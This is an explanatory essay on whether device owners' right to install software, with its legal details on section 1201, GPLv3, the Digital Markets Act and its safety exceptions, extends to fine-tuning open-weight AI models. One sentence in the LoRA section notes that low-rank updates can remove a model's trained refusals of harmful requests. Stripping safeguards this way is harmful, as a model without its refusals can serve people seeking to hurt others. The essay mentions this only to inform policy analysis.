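# Does the Right to Install Software on a Device Extend to Modifying Open-Weight AI Models?

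## What it means to modify a device and to modify a model

The right to install software is the claim that a device's owner may run any software they choose on it, including a replacement operating system. Repair and free-software campaigners make this claim for phones, routers and other computers that people own but cannot fully control, and lawmakers have granted parts of it, with exceptions for safety. In 2022 the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) announced, in *EU Ecodesign*, an open letter co-signed by 38 organisations and companies that asked European Union legislators for a right to install any software on any device. The signatories argued that people who cannot install the software they want on a device do not own it, according to the text published by epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights group.

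Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A person who downloads the weights can train them further to change how the model behaves. The right to modify is the claim that anyone who lawfully holds openly released weights may change them and run the result. Whether the arguments for the device right also support this claim depends first on what the two kinds of modification involve, and then on law and danger.

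An owner whose home router no longer gets security updates from its maker may be able to replace its firmware, the software in a device's permanent memory that operates its hardware. OpenWrt, an open-source project that began in 2004, offers free replacement firmware for many routers, including some that their makers no longer support. In the simplest method OpenWrt's developers describe, the owner opens the router's settings page in a web browser, selects "Firmware Upgrade" and uploads the OpenWrt file. The router then restarts with OpenWrt in place of the maker's software.

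Researchers at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto wanted a program that would read a radiologist's free-text report on a neck scan and list which bones had a fresh fracture. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026), Hu, Lin and colleagues describe how they further trained several small models with public weights, including Google's Gemma-3-4B, on 1,064 of the hospital's reports from 2017. They tested them on 7,503 reports from the next five years. Before this training, Gemma-3-4B caught 93% of the fractures, averaged over eight places in the neck, but only 54% of the fractures it listed were real. Afterwards it caught 90%, and 88% of those it listed were real. A variant of the training method did slightly better. The finished model can run on the hospital's own machines, so patient records need not leave the building.

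The router owner and the hospital each took something another party had made, changed what it does, and ran the result on their own equipment, but they can face different obstacles.

### How a digital lock works

The router owner's upload may fail. OpenWrt's developers warn that some makers' firmware accepts only a particular file. On some routers, the bootloader, which is the first program that runs when a device powers on, also blocks outside firmware. The bootloader starts the hardware, checks that the operating system is authentic and hands control to it, according to *Bootloader Relocking* by the phone-software company iodé.

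Android phones are a good example because the mechanism is publicly documented in the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*. It uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The manufacturer signs every version of the system it distributes with a private key that it keeps secret. The phone stores the matching public key, usually in memory that nobody can rewrite, and uses it to check that the software was signed with the private key and has not changed since. Nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

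At start-up, the bootloader checks whether the phone is locked. On an unlocked phone, it shows a warning and starts whatever system it finds. It starts a locked phone's system only if the signature is valid. A locked phone also prevents its owner from writing new system software into its memory. The signature check concerns only who signed the software, so a locked phone would not start an owner's system even if it were safer and more up to date than the maker's.

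Manufacturers have a security reason for such locks. The Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* advises makers to ship retail phones locked, so that attackers cannot compromise a phone by installing their own system. Most Android phones ship locked. Where the maker permits unlocking, the owner turns on an option in the developer settings, restarts the phone into its bootloader, sends an unlock command and accepts a warning. The phone then erases its data so that a thief cannot read it by unlocking the phone. The maker decides in advance which phones support unlocking, and owners of other phones have no official way to unlock them.

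Unlocking a phone makes it less secure, because it will then also start a system that an attacker has tampered with. Owners of Google's Pixel phones can avoid this by adding their own public key. The bootloader then still checks signatures, but it accepts the owner's as well as the maker's. A lock therefore conflicts with an owner's freedom to install software only when the maker alone holds a working key.

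### What fine-tuning changes

The hospital faced no such lock. An open-weight model's weights are numbers in a file that anyone can download. Most of them are arranged in matrices, rectangular grids by which the model multiplies its input at each layer. Fine-tuning is further training on new data. The modifier gives the model an example, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for the whole set of examples.

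Adjusting every weight takes a great deal of memory. Most modifiers therefore use a shortcut from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, whose title abbreviates "low-rank adaptation". They leave the original matrix W alone and learn a separate correction to it, which they build by multiplying two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

B and A together hold fewer numbers than W because of their shapes. Multiplying a column of three numbers by a row of three numbers fills a grid of nine, so six numbers determine all nine, and the reduction is greater for larger grids. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. In an update of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so the modifier trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W contains.

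B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves as its developer released it. Training changes only B and A. Afterward, the modifier can add BA to W, which gives a model of the same size and speed as the original, or keep B and A in a small separate file and add or remove the correction at will. On GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu, Shen and colleagues applied rank-4 updates to some of the matrices and cut the file needed for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

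Although training adjusts only 0.4% as many numbers as W contains, adding BA can change every entry in W, because BA is also a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. The changes are limited to patterns that eight columns and eight rows can generate, but these are enough for many purposes, including removing a model's trained refusals of harmful requests.

*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes another hospital case, from Emory University in Atlanta. The task was to sort reports of bleeding in the skull by how recent the bleeding was. The team applied rank-8 updates to Gemma-3-12B, using 2,000 real reports labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score rose from 0.667 to 0.845, against 0.850 for GPT-4o itself. The test set had only 100 reports, and two of the four categories had five or six positive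 cases each, so the comparison with GPT-4o is rough. The team estimates that training needs 15 to 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single consumer card can provide. Its reasons for wanting its own model resemble a device owner's: patient data generally cannot leave the institution, every query to a hosted model costs money, and the provider can change or withdraw that model after the hospital has validated it.

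### Open weights and open-source AI

People often call models like Gemma "open source", but a weights file doesn't include the data and code needed to rebuild the model, which open-source AI makes available. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes how this limits outside engineers. With the weights of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, they can specialise the model for a task or adjust its responses, but they cannot retrain it from the beginning, and could not have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3. Apple was able to build its operating system Darwin out of open-source projects because it had their source code and not just the finished programs. The paper compares a set of weights to a cake, from which nobody can recover the exact ingredients and method. If a model has learned an odd behaviour from its training data, outsiders can often remove it with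 further training, but they can only guess where it came from.

*Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by the same three authors, goes further and divides an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, and the article treats "open or closed" as too crude a basis for policy. The weights matter most for the right to modify because they are enough for fine-tuning.

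The two cases also differ in a way that follows from how the technologies work, not from these authors' arguments. The router owner replaces the maker's software with someone else's, while the hospital keeps the developer's model and alters it. Installing OpenWrt is closest to running a different model on the hospital's computer, which nobody prevents. Fine-tuning is more like patching the maker's own firmware. A device owner who claims the right to install software relies on owning the hardware, but a holder of weights who claims the right to modify them needs some claim to the weights themselves.

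### Permission, ability and means

Modifying a device or a model requires permission, ability, and means. Permission is the absence of a legal bar, ability is the absence of a technical lock, and means are the tools and information needed for the work.

The owner of a locked phone is often unable to change its software. The law may also prohibit it, since anti-circumvention rules such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbid breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work. Changing the law would not by itself remove the lock, so the phone would still not start an unsigned operating system. Owners' ability to modify a device can also depend on what its maker publishes. OpenWrt exists because Linksys built the firmware of its WRT54G routers on code whose licence required the company to publish its own version, which outside developers could then build on.

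Anyone who holds ordinary open weights can modify them as soon as the download finishes. The hospital's computer doesn't check for Google's signature before running an altered copy of Gemma. ("Ordinary" excludes models with durable safeguards, which are meant to keep working after fine-tuning.) A hosted model, which stays on its developer's servers, is more like the locked phone. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune ChatGPT, as Nobel and colleagues note, but only through an interface that OpenAI controls and with limits on what the customer's uploaded data may contain.

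The means to modify a model vary more. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, a study of cancer-scan reports, used a consumer graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX 3090, and said that most UK hospitals were unlikely to have even that. According to *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, rules prevented Lausanne University Hospital from using external services for patient data, and limited computing capacity prevented it from using the largest open models. Good data matters as much as hardware. When Mansuri and colleagues trained Gemma on reports generated by GPT-4o instead of real ones, it did no better than the unmodified model. These shortages differ in kind from the phone owner's, because a hospital can buy a card and label its records without asking the model's developer for anything.

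Disputes over open weights mostly concern permission to modify a model, which depends on the licence terms and any limits legislators add, and responsibility for what the modified model does. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The owner of a fraudulent website built on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code. By that reasoning, a hospital would be responsible for errors that its own fine-tuning introduced. The principle is harder to apply where a developer could foresee a harmful modification, because the developer controlled the decision to release the weights.

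This also changes the kind of right at stake. Phone owners mostly want manufacturers to stop blocking them or to hand over a key. People who hold a model's weights already have what they technically need from the developer, and want licensors and governments not to forbid its use. An argument against device locks therefore does not necessarily apply to licence terms or laws that restrict what people do with weights.

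There are three positions on the right to modify. The first is that people who lawfully have a model's weights should be as free to change them as owners are to change the software on their devices. Its supporters can cite Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions signed by more than 270 companies and organisations. The second is that sufficiently capable models need controls that phones do not, because nobody can recall weights after release. Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing on this ground in July 2026, though not for a ban, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. The third is that modification should be lawful by default and restricted only where a particular model or use poses a particular danger. Applying these sources to the device right is largely an inference,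 because Microsoft's letter compares open weights with open-source software, not with phones or routers, and Anthropic's statement makes no comparison with device ownership.

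## Why device owners claim the right to install software, and what the law gives them

Campaigners defend the right to install software on several grounds. A person can accept one and reject another, and some grounds support a broader right than others.

### The arguments for the right

The most familiar ground for claiming the right to install software is ownership. In *The universal right to install any software on any device*, FSFE's open letter to EU legislators, the signatories trace the loss of ownership to locked hardware, software whose workings makers keep secret, and restrictive licence terms. Aaron Perzanowski, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has developed this complaint into a legal argument. *The End of Ownership* (2016), which he wrote with Jason Schultz, starts from the rule that a copyright holder who sells a copy loses control over that copy. The buyer of a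 book can lend it, resell it or write in its margins without asking the publisher. Perzanowski and Schultz argue that digital locks and licence terms let sellers keep control they used to lose when they sold a copy. Perzanowski's *The Right to Repair* (2022) extends the argument to machines that their owners cannot repair.

Owning a router is a good reason to be free to replace its firmware. It is a weaker reason to make the manufacturer help, for instance by handing over a key or documenting a chip, because sellers are not usually obliged to help buyers alter what they bought.

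One of these arguments is about waste. According to the FSFE signatories, many connected devices take more energy and natural resources to make than they use in their working lives, and people discard them when the software fails or the updates end. Installing another operating system would keep the hardware in use. More than a hundred organisations and companies support the letter, including the German conservation group NABU, the phone maker Fairphone and Back Market, which sells refurbished electronics. This argument would apply equally to a leased phone, and it can justify duties on makers as well as freedom for owners. It is weaker for equipment that consumes most of its energy in use, because an efficient replacement may save more energy than it takes to build.

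A lock also lets a device's maker decide who else may sell apps, repairs or supplies for it. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026), Michael Weinberg, who directs a centre for innovation law at New York University, describes his petitions to the US Copyright Office for permission to break the locks on 3D printers so that owners can use other companies' printing materials. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on such petitions, said that the ban on breaking locks must not harm competition, repair or the repurposing of devices (NTIA, 2024).

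The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports free-software projects, has argued that router owners need to be able to install other firmware for security. If the maker stops fixing flaws in the original firmware, owners otherwise cannot fix them by replacing it. This argument depends on the replacement being better maintained than the original, which is likely for a router its maker has abandoned but less likely for a new phone. Some owners also want to change a device's software for privacy, even while it still receives updates. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that petitioners have asked the Copyright Office to let owners break into smart televisions and remove automatic content recognition, software that identifies what is on the screen.

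The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the US organisation from which FSFE took its name and principles, starts from the program rather than the device. It believes everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, and share the original or the changed version. On this view, a locked device is objectionable even when it works perfectly, because whoever controls the software has power over the user. The FSF has supported exemptions in its comments to the Copyright Office, but it wants Congress to repeal the ban itself. Of these arguments, the FSF's is the closest to a claim about model weights, because it covers altering a program as well as replacing one.

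The FSFE signatories make four demands. They want people to be free to choose the operating system and other software on their devices, and to choose which company's online service a device connects to. They want makers to use open standards, so that devices from different companies work together and owners can move their data between them. They also want makers to publish the source code of drivers, tools and interfaces under a free licence. This last demand matters because a phone that accepts any operating system is of little use if nobody outside the company knows how to run its camera or modem. The signatories oppose any legal, technical or other obstacle to reusing a device for any purpose, with no exception for safety. US and EU law both give owners much narrower rights.

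### How section 1201 works

Congress added section 1201 to US copyright law in 1998. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes bypassing, removing or deactivating the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The film and music industries were worried about copying, but firmware is also a copyrighted work. A bootloader's signature check can therefore count as a protected measure, and a phone's owner can break the law by bypassing it, even if they copy nothing.

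Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a lawful purpose is a defence. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit refused to apply the ban to a universal remote control for garage doors, because opening one's own garage had no reasonable relation to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected the need for a link to infringement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played an online game automatically. An owner whose defence fails risks damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, and wilful circumvention for financial gain is a crime.

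The law separately bans making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying a product or service that is primarily designed for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention but not from the ban on supplying tools, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains in a footnote. An owner may therefore have permission to open a device, but few owners can write the necessary program themselves, and a company that sells them one could be breaking the law.

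Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the statute. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) lists them, including certain encryption research, security testing, and reverse engineering that lets programs work together. Anyone whose purpose is not covered needs a temporary exemption, which lasts three years.

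The burden is on the person who wants the exemption. The Copyright Office presumes that the ban applies to every kind of work until someone meets the criteria for a particular class, as the Federal Register (2012) records. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hamper lawful uses of that class in the next three years, according to the Federal Register (2024). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, weighs the evidence under five statutory factors:

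- the availability of copyrighted works for use;
- their availability for nonprofit archives, preservation and education;
- the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
- the effect of circumvention on the market for the works, or on their value;
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

Ownership, waste and competition in repair are not among the four specific factors. Campaigners therefore have to base their case on lawful uses of copyrighted code, or hope that the Librarian counts their reasons under the last, open-ended factor.

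A proceeding takes well over a year. The Office first collects petitions and groups the new ones into classes. Supporters of each class then submit their evidence, opponents respond, and supporters reply. After hearings and consultation with NTIA, the Register sends a recommendation to the Librarian, who issues the final rule. The cycle that ran from June 2023 to October 2024 drew 38 renewal petitions and 11 petitions for new or wider exemptions. The Office sorted those 11 into seven classes.

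Supporters of an exemption used to have to make the whole case again to renew it, because an earlier grant created no presumption in favour of another. An exemption for unlocking a phone, so that it works on a different carrier's network, lapsed this way for newly bought phones in January 2013. More than 100,000 people petitioned the White House, and in 2014 Congress restored the exemption and let owners have someone else unlock their phones.

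Since the 2018 cycle, the Office has used a shorter procedure to renew exemptions. A petitioner explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption and swears that nothing material has changed. Opponents can prevent a quick renewal only with evidence of new facts or law that makes the old record unreliable. Someone must still petition for each renewal. In the 2024 cycle, nobody petitioned to renew an exemption that let people with physical disabilities use alternative controllers for video games, and it was the only exemption the Register did not recommend renewing.

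### The smartphone and router exemptions

In 2010, the Librarian first exempted jailbreaking, which means removing a maker's restrictions on what software a phone will run. The form that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used to petition for renewal of a similar exemption for smart televisions summarizes the smartphone exemption as allowing jailbreaking to "interoperate with or to remove software applications". It separately lists moving to another carrier's network.

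The full regulation is narrower than that summary. It covers smartphones and "portable all-purpose mobile computing devices", which must be designed primarily to run a wide variety of programs rather than play one type of media, have an operating system designed mainly for mobile use, and be intended by their maker to be carried or worn. This includes tablets but not games consoles. The applications must be "lawfully obtained", which excludes pirated ones. The owner must break the lock for the "sole purpose" of making those applications work with the programs on the device, or to remove software. Someone who breaks it partly to copy films is not exempt.

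The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) later extended the jailbreaking exemptions to routers, after the Software Freedom Conservancy asked for permission to install free firmware on them. The regulation also covers other "dedicated network devices", such as modems, switches and access points. It has the same sole-purpose condition and also requires that the person not be seeking unauthorised access to other copyrighted works. It applies only to lawfully owned devices, so a person who rents a router from an internet provider may not be able to rely on it.

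Both regulations use the term "software applications" and don't mention operating systems. Replacement firmware such as OpenWrt is more than an application in the everyday sense, but the Conservancy sought the router exemption for this kind of firmware, which suggests that the Office reads the term broadly.

Neither exemption obliges a manufacturer to remove a lock, or stops it from fitting a stronger one to the next model.

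### Where the 2027 rulemaking stands

These exemptions run until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office received 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the exemptions. The exemption for repairing medical devices must go through the full rulemaking procedure because opponents of its renewal produced enough new evidence to require it. No one opposed Weinberg's 3D-printer petition. If the Librarian agrees with the Register, the smartphone and router exemptions will last until October 2030.

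In its October 28, 2026 notice, the Office also opened ten classes for comment, including the disputed medical one. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, counts 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions behind these classes, more than twice as many as in the previous cycle. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22.

None of the six classes that Gayed describes concerns the modification of AI models. They cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two uses of video games; Gayed does not identify the other four. The notice does discuss AI as a use of other people's works. Publishers had raised AI training, and the Office replied that an existing exemption, within its limits, already lets researchers at nonprofit institutions break digital locks to assemble training data. In the previous cycle, the Office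 refused a proposed exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems themselves, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

A new Section 1201 exemption for open-weight models would do little for a hospital that wants to fine-tune Gemma, because the section applies to people who bypass a digital lock, and ordinary open weights have none.

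### Two rules that make the maker open the lock

Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the FSF published in 2007, deals with the lock directly. The GPL lets anyone use and change a program, provided that whoever distributes it also makes the source code available. TiVo, which made a television recorder, had published the source code for its version of the Linux operating-system kernel, as version 2 of the licence required, but built the recorder to reject any copy that an owner had changed. TiVo's customers therefore had the code and permission to modify it, but could not run the modified program on their own recorders.

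Under version 3, a company that sells or leases a household product containing the licensed software must supply "Installation Information" along with the source code. The licence defines this as any methods, procedures, authorisation keys or other information that a person needs to install and run a modified version on that product. The information must be enough to ensure that the program isn't blocked from working solely because someone modified it. A maker does not have to reveal its own private key if it gives owners another way to install modified software, such as letting them add their own key, as Google's Pixel phones do. A company that distributes the software also gives up any legal power to forbid circumvention when people are exercising their rights under the licence.

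The duty does not apply if the software sits in memory that neither the maker nor anyone else can rewrite. The maker need not offer support, a warranty or updates for a modified version, and a device may be denied network access if the modification seriously disrupts the network. Most importantly, the duty binds only companies that choose to use software under version 3. Android phones run on the Linux kernel, which its creator, Linus Torvalds, kept under version 2.

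Article 6(4) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 regulation, requires "gatekeepers" to "allow and technically enable" people to install and effectively use other companies' apps and app stores on the gatekeepers' operating systems. Gatekeepers are very large platform companies that the European Commission designates, including Apple and Google. They must give people both permission and the technical ability to install this software, so a company that dropped a ban from its contracts but kept the block in its software would not comply. They must also let people easily set a downloaded app or app store as the default. Gatekeepers may still take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the device or system. Apple opened iPhones in the EU to rival app stores in March 2024.

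Article 6(4) applies to far more phones than version 3 of the GPL does, but it gives their owners less. It covers apps that run on the gatekeeper's operating system, but gives no right to replace that system. If a phone no longer receives updates, its owner can install a different app store, but the operating system will still be outdated. The GPL's duty would let the owner change the system itself if the maker had built it from software under version 3. Even together, the two rules meet only part of the first FSFE demand.

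### What manufacturers object to

Torvalds stayed with version 2 because he believed that a software licence should govern the software, and that the people who build a machine should decide what it will run. He thought a buyer who dislikes their decision can buy something else. The FSF replies that the freedom to change a program means little if the only machine a person has will not run the changed version. Torvalds's argument is strongest where buyers have a real choice of open devices and know about the lock before they pay, and weakest for a phone that loses support years after the sale.

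Manufacturers also defend repair restrictions as part of how they design and service their products. The US Federal Trade Commission examined their justifications in *Nixing the Fix* (2021) and found little evidence for them. This finding applies only partly to installing a new operating system, which changes what the maker built, whereas repair usually restores it.

In the 2024 proceeding, the industry associations ITI and TechNet argued that a proposed repair class grouped a loose and diverse range of technologies, although the statute requires "a particular class of works" and the Office looks for enough in common across the devices. The proposed class also included industrial machinery, but the Librarian exempted only retail food-preparation equipment, such as ice-cream machines. The "particular class" requirement makes a universal right to install almost impossible to obtain through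 section 1201, however good the arguments for it, so petitioners have to win exemptions for one type of device at a time.

Other objections rest on intellectual property. AdvaMed, which represents makers of medical equipment, told the Copyright Office in 2026 that servicing software and manuals are separate works from the software that operates a machine, and that manufacturers lock, sell and license them separately. If so, a hospital that buys a scanner has not bought the means to service it. According to Gayed, Trimedx, a company that maintains hospital equipment and had petitioned for renewal of the exemption, described a case in which locks kept it from the software keys it needed for a repair, leaving a choice between the manufacturer's inflated prices and a machine that did not work. AdvaMed's point is a serious objection to the ownership argument, because owning a device does not by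 itself give anyone a right to a different work that the maker never sold them. It does not answer the competition argument, which objects to a single company controlling both the machine and its repair.

When Apple opposed the first jailbreaking exemption, it argued that jailbreaking infringed its copyright because it requires making a changed copy of the iPhone's operating system. The Register disagreed in 2010 and considered the change likely to be fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying and adaptation. A typical jailbreak altered fewer than 50 bytes of code out of more than 8 million. The Register also concluded that Apple's objection to unapproved apps concerned its interests as a device maker and distributor, not as a software copyright owner.

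The reasoning about Apple's motives could apply to an AI developer that wanted to control what people do with a model after releasing it. The reasoning about quantity would be harder to apply, because fine-tuning can change every weight in a matrix, and the person modifying the model keeps and uses nearly everything the developer made.

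## The safety exceptions to the device right

Some objections to the right to install concern other people's safety more than the maker's business. A reprogrammed engine can pollute the air, and a reprogrammed radio can drown out another signal. To prevent harm, lawmakers and companies have written safety exceptions that withhold or limit the right, and even version 3 of the GPL contains one.

### Medical equipment

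Hospitals often hire independent companies to service their scanners, and a technician may have to bypass the manufacturer's lock to read the error log. Two such companies, Summit Imaging and Transtate Equipment, asked the Copyright Office for an exemption in the 2021 cycle, as TechNation reported. Opponents replied that hospitals could already get adequate repairs from authorised services.

Makers also feared that outside servicers could make machines unsafe for patients. The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), which represents scanner makers, called these servicers "unauthorized and unregulated" in a statement published by its parent body, NEMA (2024). In a 2018 report, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, found too little evidence to conclude that outside servicing was a widespread public health problem, and judged that many outside servicers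 did safe work.

The Librarian granted the exemption in 2021. It covers the programs that control a lawfully acquired medical device, and related data files, when breaking the lock is "a necessary step to allow the diagnosis, maintenance, or repair" of the device. A hospital may therefore break a lock to fix a scanner, but not, under this exemption, to add a new function.

MITA and AdvaMed sued in February 2022. A district court dismissed the case, and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit revived it in 2024. On September 1, 2026, the same appeals court upheld the exemption in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026, published by LAW.co). The associations had to show that the Librarian had acted unreasonably given the agency's evidence. They argued that repair software is a separate product, and that outside servicers use it for its intended purpose without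 a licence. The court found that they had given the agency no evidence of such a product. One association had told the agency that imaging software has no market apart from the devices. The judges also accepted that servicers sell their labour and not the software, and noted that the exemption does not let servicers keep copies for use on other machines.

None of that reasoning concerns patients. Fair use depends mainly on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market, so copying done for a reckless repair could still be fair use. Concerns about unregulated servicers are a better argument for regulating them, which is the FDA's job, than for using copyright law to keep them out.

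The exemption is nevertheless in doubt, because it is the only one that the U.S. Copyright Office is sending back through the full rulemaking. Philips and AdvaMed objected to its renewal, according to Gayed. Comments were due four weeks after the ruling. AdvaMed argued that servicing software is a separate work, the same argument that had just failed in court for lack of evidence.

### Vehicles and emissions

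In 2015 the Librarian of Congress let owners break the locks on software that controls cars, trucks and tractors, for "diagnosis, repair or lawful modification". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had opposed the exemption because it expected owners to reprogram engines for more power and raise their emissions. The Librarian delayed the exemption for a year so that the EPA and the Department of Transportation could prepare. The exemption did not cover systems designed mainly for entertainment or remote communication, and it did not apply where breaking the lock violated another law, including the two agencies' regulations.

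A few weeks before the Librarian published this rule, the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to run their full emission controls only during tests. Campaigners for the exemption pointed out that digital locks had made it harder for outsiders to inspect such code. The scandal showed that a lock can also hide a manufacturer's violations, though it did not refute the EPA's fear about owners.

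The Librarian widened the exemption in 2018 so that owners could have someone else do the work, and added boats in 2021. The exemption still covers only lawful modification and, by its own terms, is no defence under other laws. The main one is the Clean Air Act, which forbids removing or disabling a vehicle's emission controls, though a mechanic may disable them temporarily during a repair and then restore them. An owner can therefore change the software as long as the car stays within the law, and the government has to prove any tampering it suspects.

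### Radio equipment

Weather radar at some US airports shares part of the 5 GHz band with Wi-Fi routers. The routers are supposed to detect the radar and move to another channel. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) traced interference to transmitters that people had modified or set up illegally. In 2014, it then required makers of equipment in this band to add security features so that third parties could not reprogram a device to transmit outside its certified limits.

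The rule concerned only the radio, but the following March FCC staff went further and issued guidance asking makers to explain how they prevented owners from installing outside firmware. The guidance named DD-WRT, a free alternative much like OpenWrt. Locking the whole router was the easiest way for a maker to satisfy the staff. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and some 260 other experts objected, partly because owners need replacement firmware to fix security flaws. In November 2015 the FCC revised the guidance and said it did not intend to ban open-source firmware.

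TP-Link, a large router maker, nevertheless began to lock its US models in 2016. That August, it paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case about routers that could exceed the permitted power. It also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that owners could install other firmware. Linksys had already taken a more precise approach with its WRT routers, storing the radio limits where replacement firmware could not change them and leaving the rest of the software open. The 2014 rule remains in force.

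The European Union's rule is broader. Under Article 3(3)(i) of its 2014 Radio Equipment Directive, equipment must accept software only where the two have been shown to comply in combination. According to FSFE's *Activities*, this may make it impossible to install custom software on most radio devices, because makers would have to block anything they had not certified. The article does not reserve certification to makers, and under the directive's preamble, the check should not be used to shut out independent software. But a volunteer project could hardly test its firmware on hundreds of router models, so in practice the maker would often decide what software a router accepts.

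The article applies only to classes of equipment that the European Commission names. By the end of 2025 the Commission had named none, so the feared lock was still only a possibility.

### Networks and apps

Version 3 of the GPL lets a network operator refuse access to a modified device if the modification itself "materially and adversely affects the operation of the network", or if it breaks the network's rules and protocols for communication. A phone company could not rely on this clause to disconnect a customer merely for running altered software. An owner who is refused access loses only the connection and keeps the modified program. The second ground is looser, because an operator may write some of the rules itself, and the licence names nobody to settle a dispute.

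Article 6(4) of the Digital Markets Act makes the company justify its restrictions, which reverses the burden in section 1201. The measures a gatekeeper takes to protect its hardware or operating system from outside apps must be "strictly necessary and proportionate". The same test applies to any settings it offers to help people protect their own security, and these cannot be the default settings.

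Apple's main safety measure under this article is notarisation, a review of every iPhone app that a developer wants to distribute outside Apple's store. The review checks for malware, among other things. Apple can therefore still block software it does not sell. Whether a refusal is lawful depends on the danger the app poses to the phone, and Apple's dislike of the app's content or business would not be enough.

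In August 2025 Google announced a wider check on Android. Certified devices, the ones that ship with Google's apps, would block apps from developers who had not verified their identity. Google wants to stop scammers who phone people, pretend to be their bank and talk them into installing a malicious app, then return under a new name when Google blocks it. Google reported finding over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in those from its own store.

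A developer who wants to distribute an app widely must give Google a legal name and contact details, pay a fee and register the app. F-Droid, a store for free-software apps, objected that it could not make its volunteer developers register and could not register their apps for them. In November 2025 Google promised to give experienced users a way to install unregistered apps. Under the process Google described in March 2026, the owner turns on developer options, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits a day. Hobbyists can also share apps with a small number of devices without the full identity check.

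Google scheduled the requirement to begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to spread worldwide from 2027. It does not affect phones whose owners have installed an uncertified operating system. In the EU, Google would probably have to justify it under Article 6(4), since it restricts the installation of outside apps.

### 3D printers

In 2015 the Librarian granted the exemption Weinberg had sought for using other companies' materials in 3D printers. The exemption had one large exclusion, for printers that make goods for commerce if production of those goods is subject to "legal or regulatory oversight" or a related certification process.

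The exclusion responded to a fear that untested material might end up in an aircraft part or a medical implant. But safety rules also cover many ordinary products, including toys, and the same printer can make both toys and machine parts, so a small business could not easily tell whether the exemption applied to its printer. It could also lose the exemption without having made anything dangerous, because the exclusion depended on the kind of goods the printer produced, not on whether the material was unsafe.

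Weinberg asked the Librarian to drop the exclusion, and the 2018 rule did so. The agencies that regulate aircraft parts and implants kept all their powers. The exemption still applies only if the sole purpose of breaking the lock is to use other material, so it does not cover replacing the printer's firmware.

State lawmakers have since turned to a different danger: people who cannot legally buy a gun can print one without a serial number. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that police recovered and submitted about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures do not show how many were printed. *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), by Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that supports the new laws, offers more direct evidence. It describes 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in the bedroom of an 18-year-old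 in San Jose.

New York acted first, in May 2026. The state's new section on *Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in New York unless it has blocking technology. Before each print, software would compare the design with a library of gun parts and block anything too similar. The attorney general can authorise sales of printers without the technology to certain licence holders, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE* (2026).

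The ban is not yet in force. According to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, the state has 90 days to convene an expert group, which then has a year to recommend standards. Official rules follow nine months later, and the ban begins a year after that. If each step takes its full time, selling unequipped printers will become illegal around May 2029. The experts can postpone the ban if they find the technology is not yet feasible.

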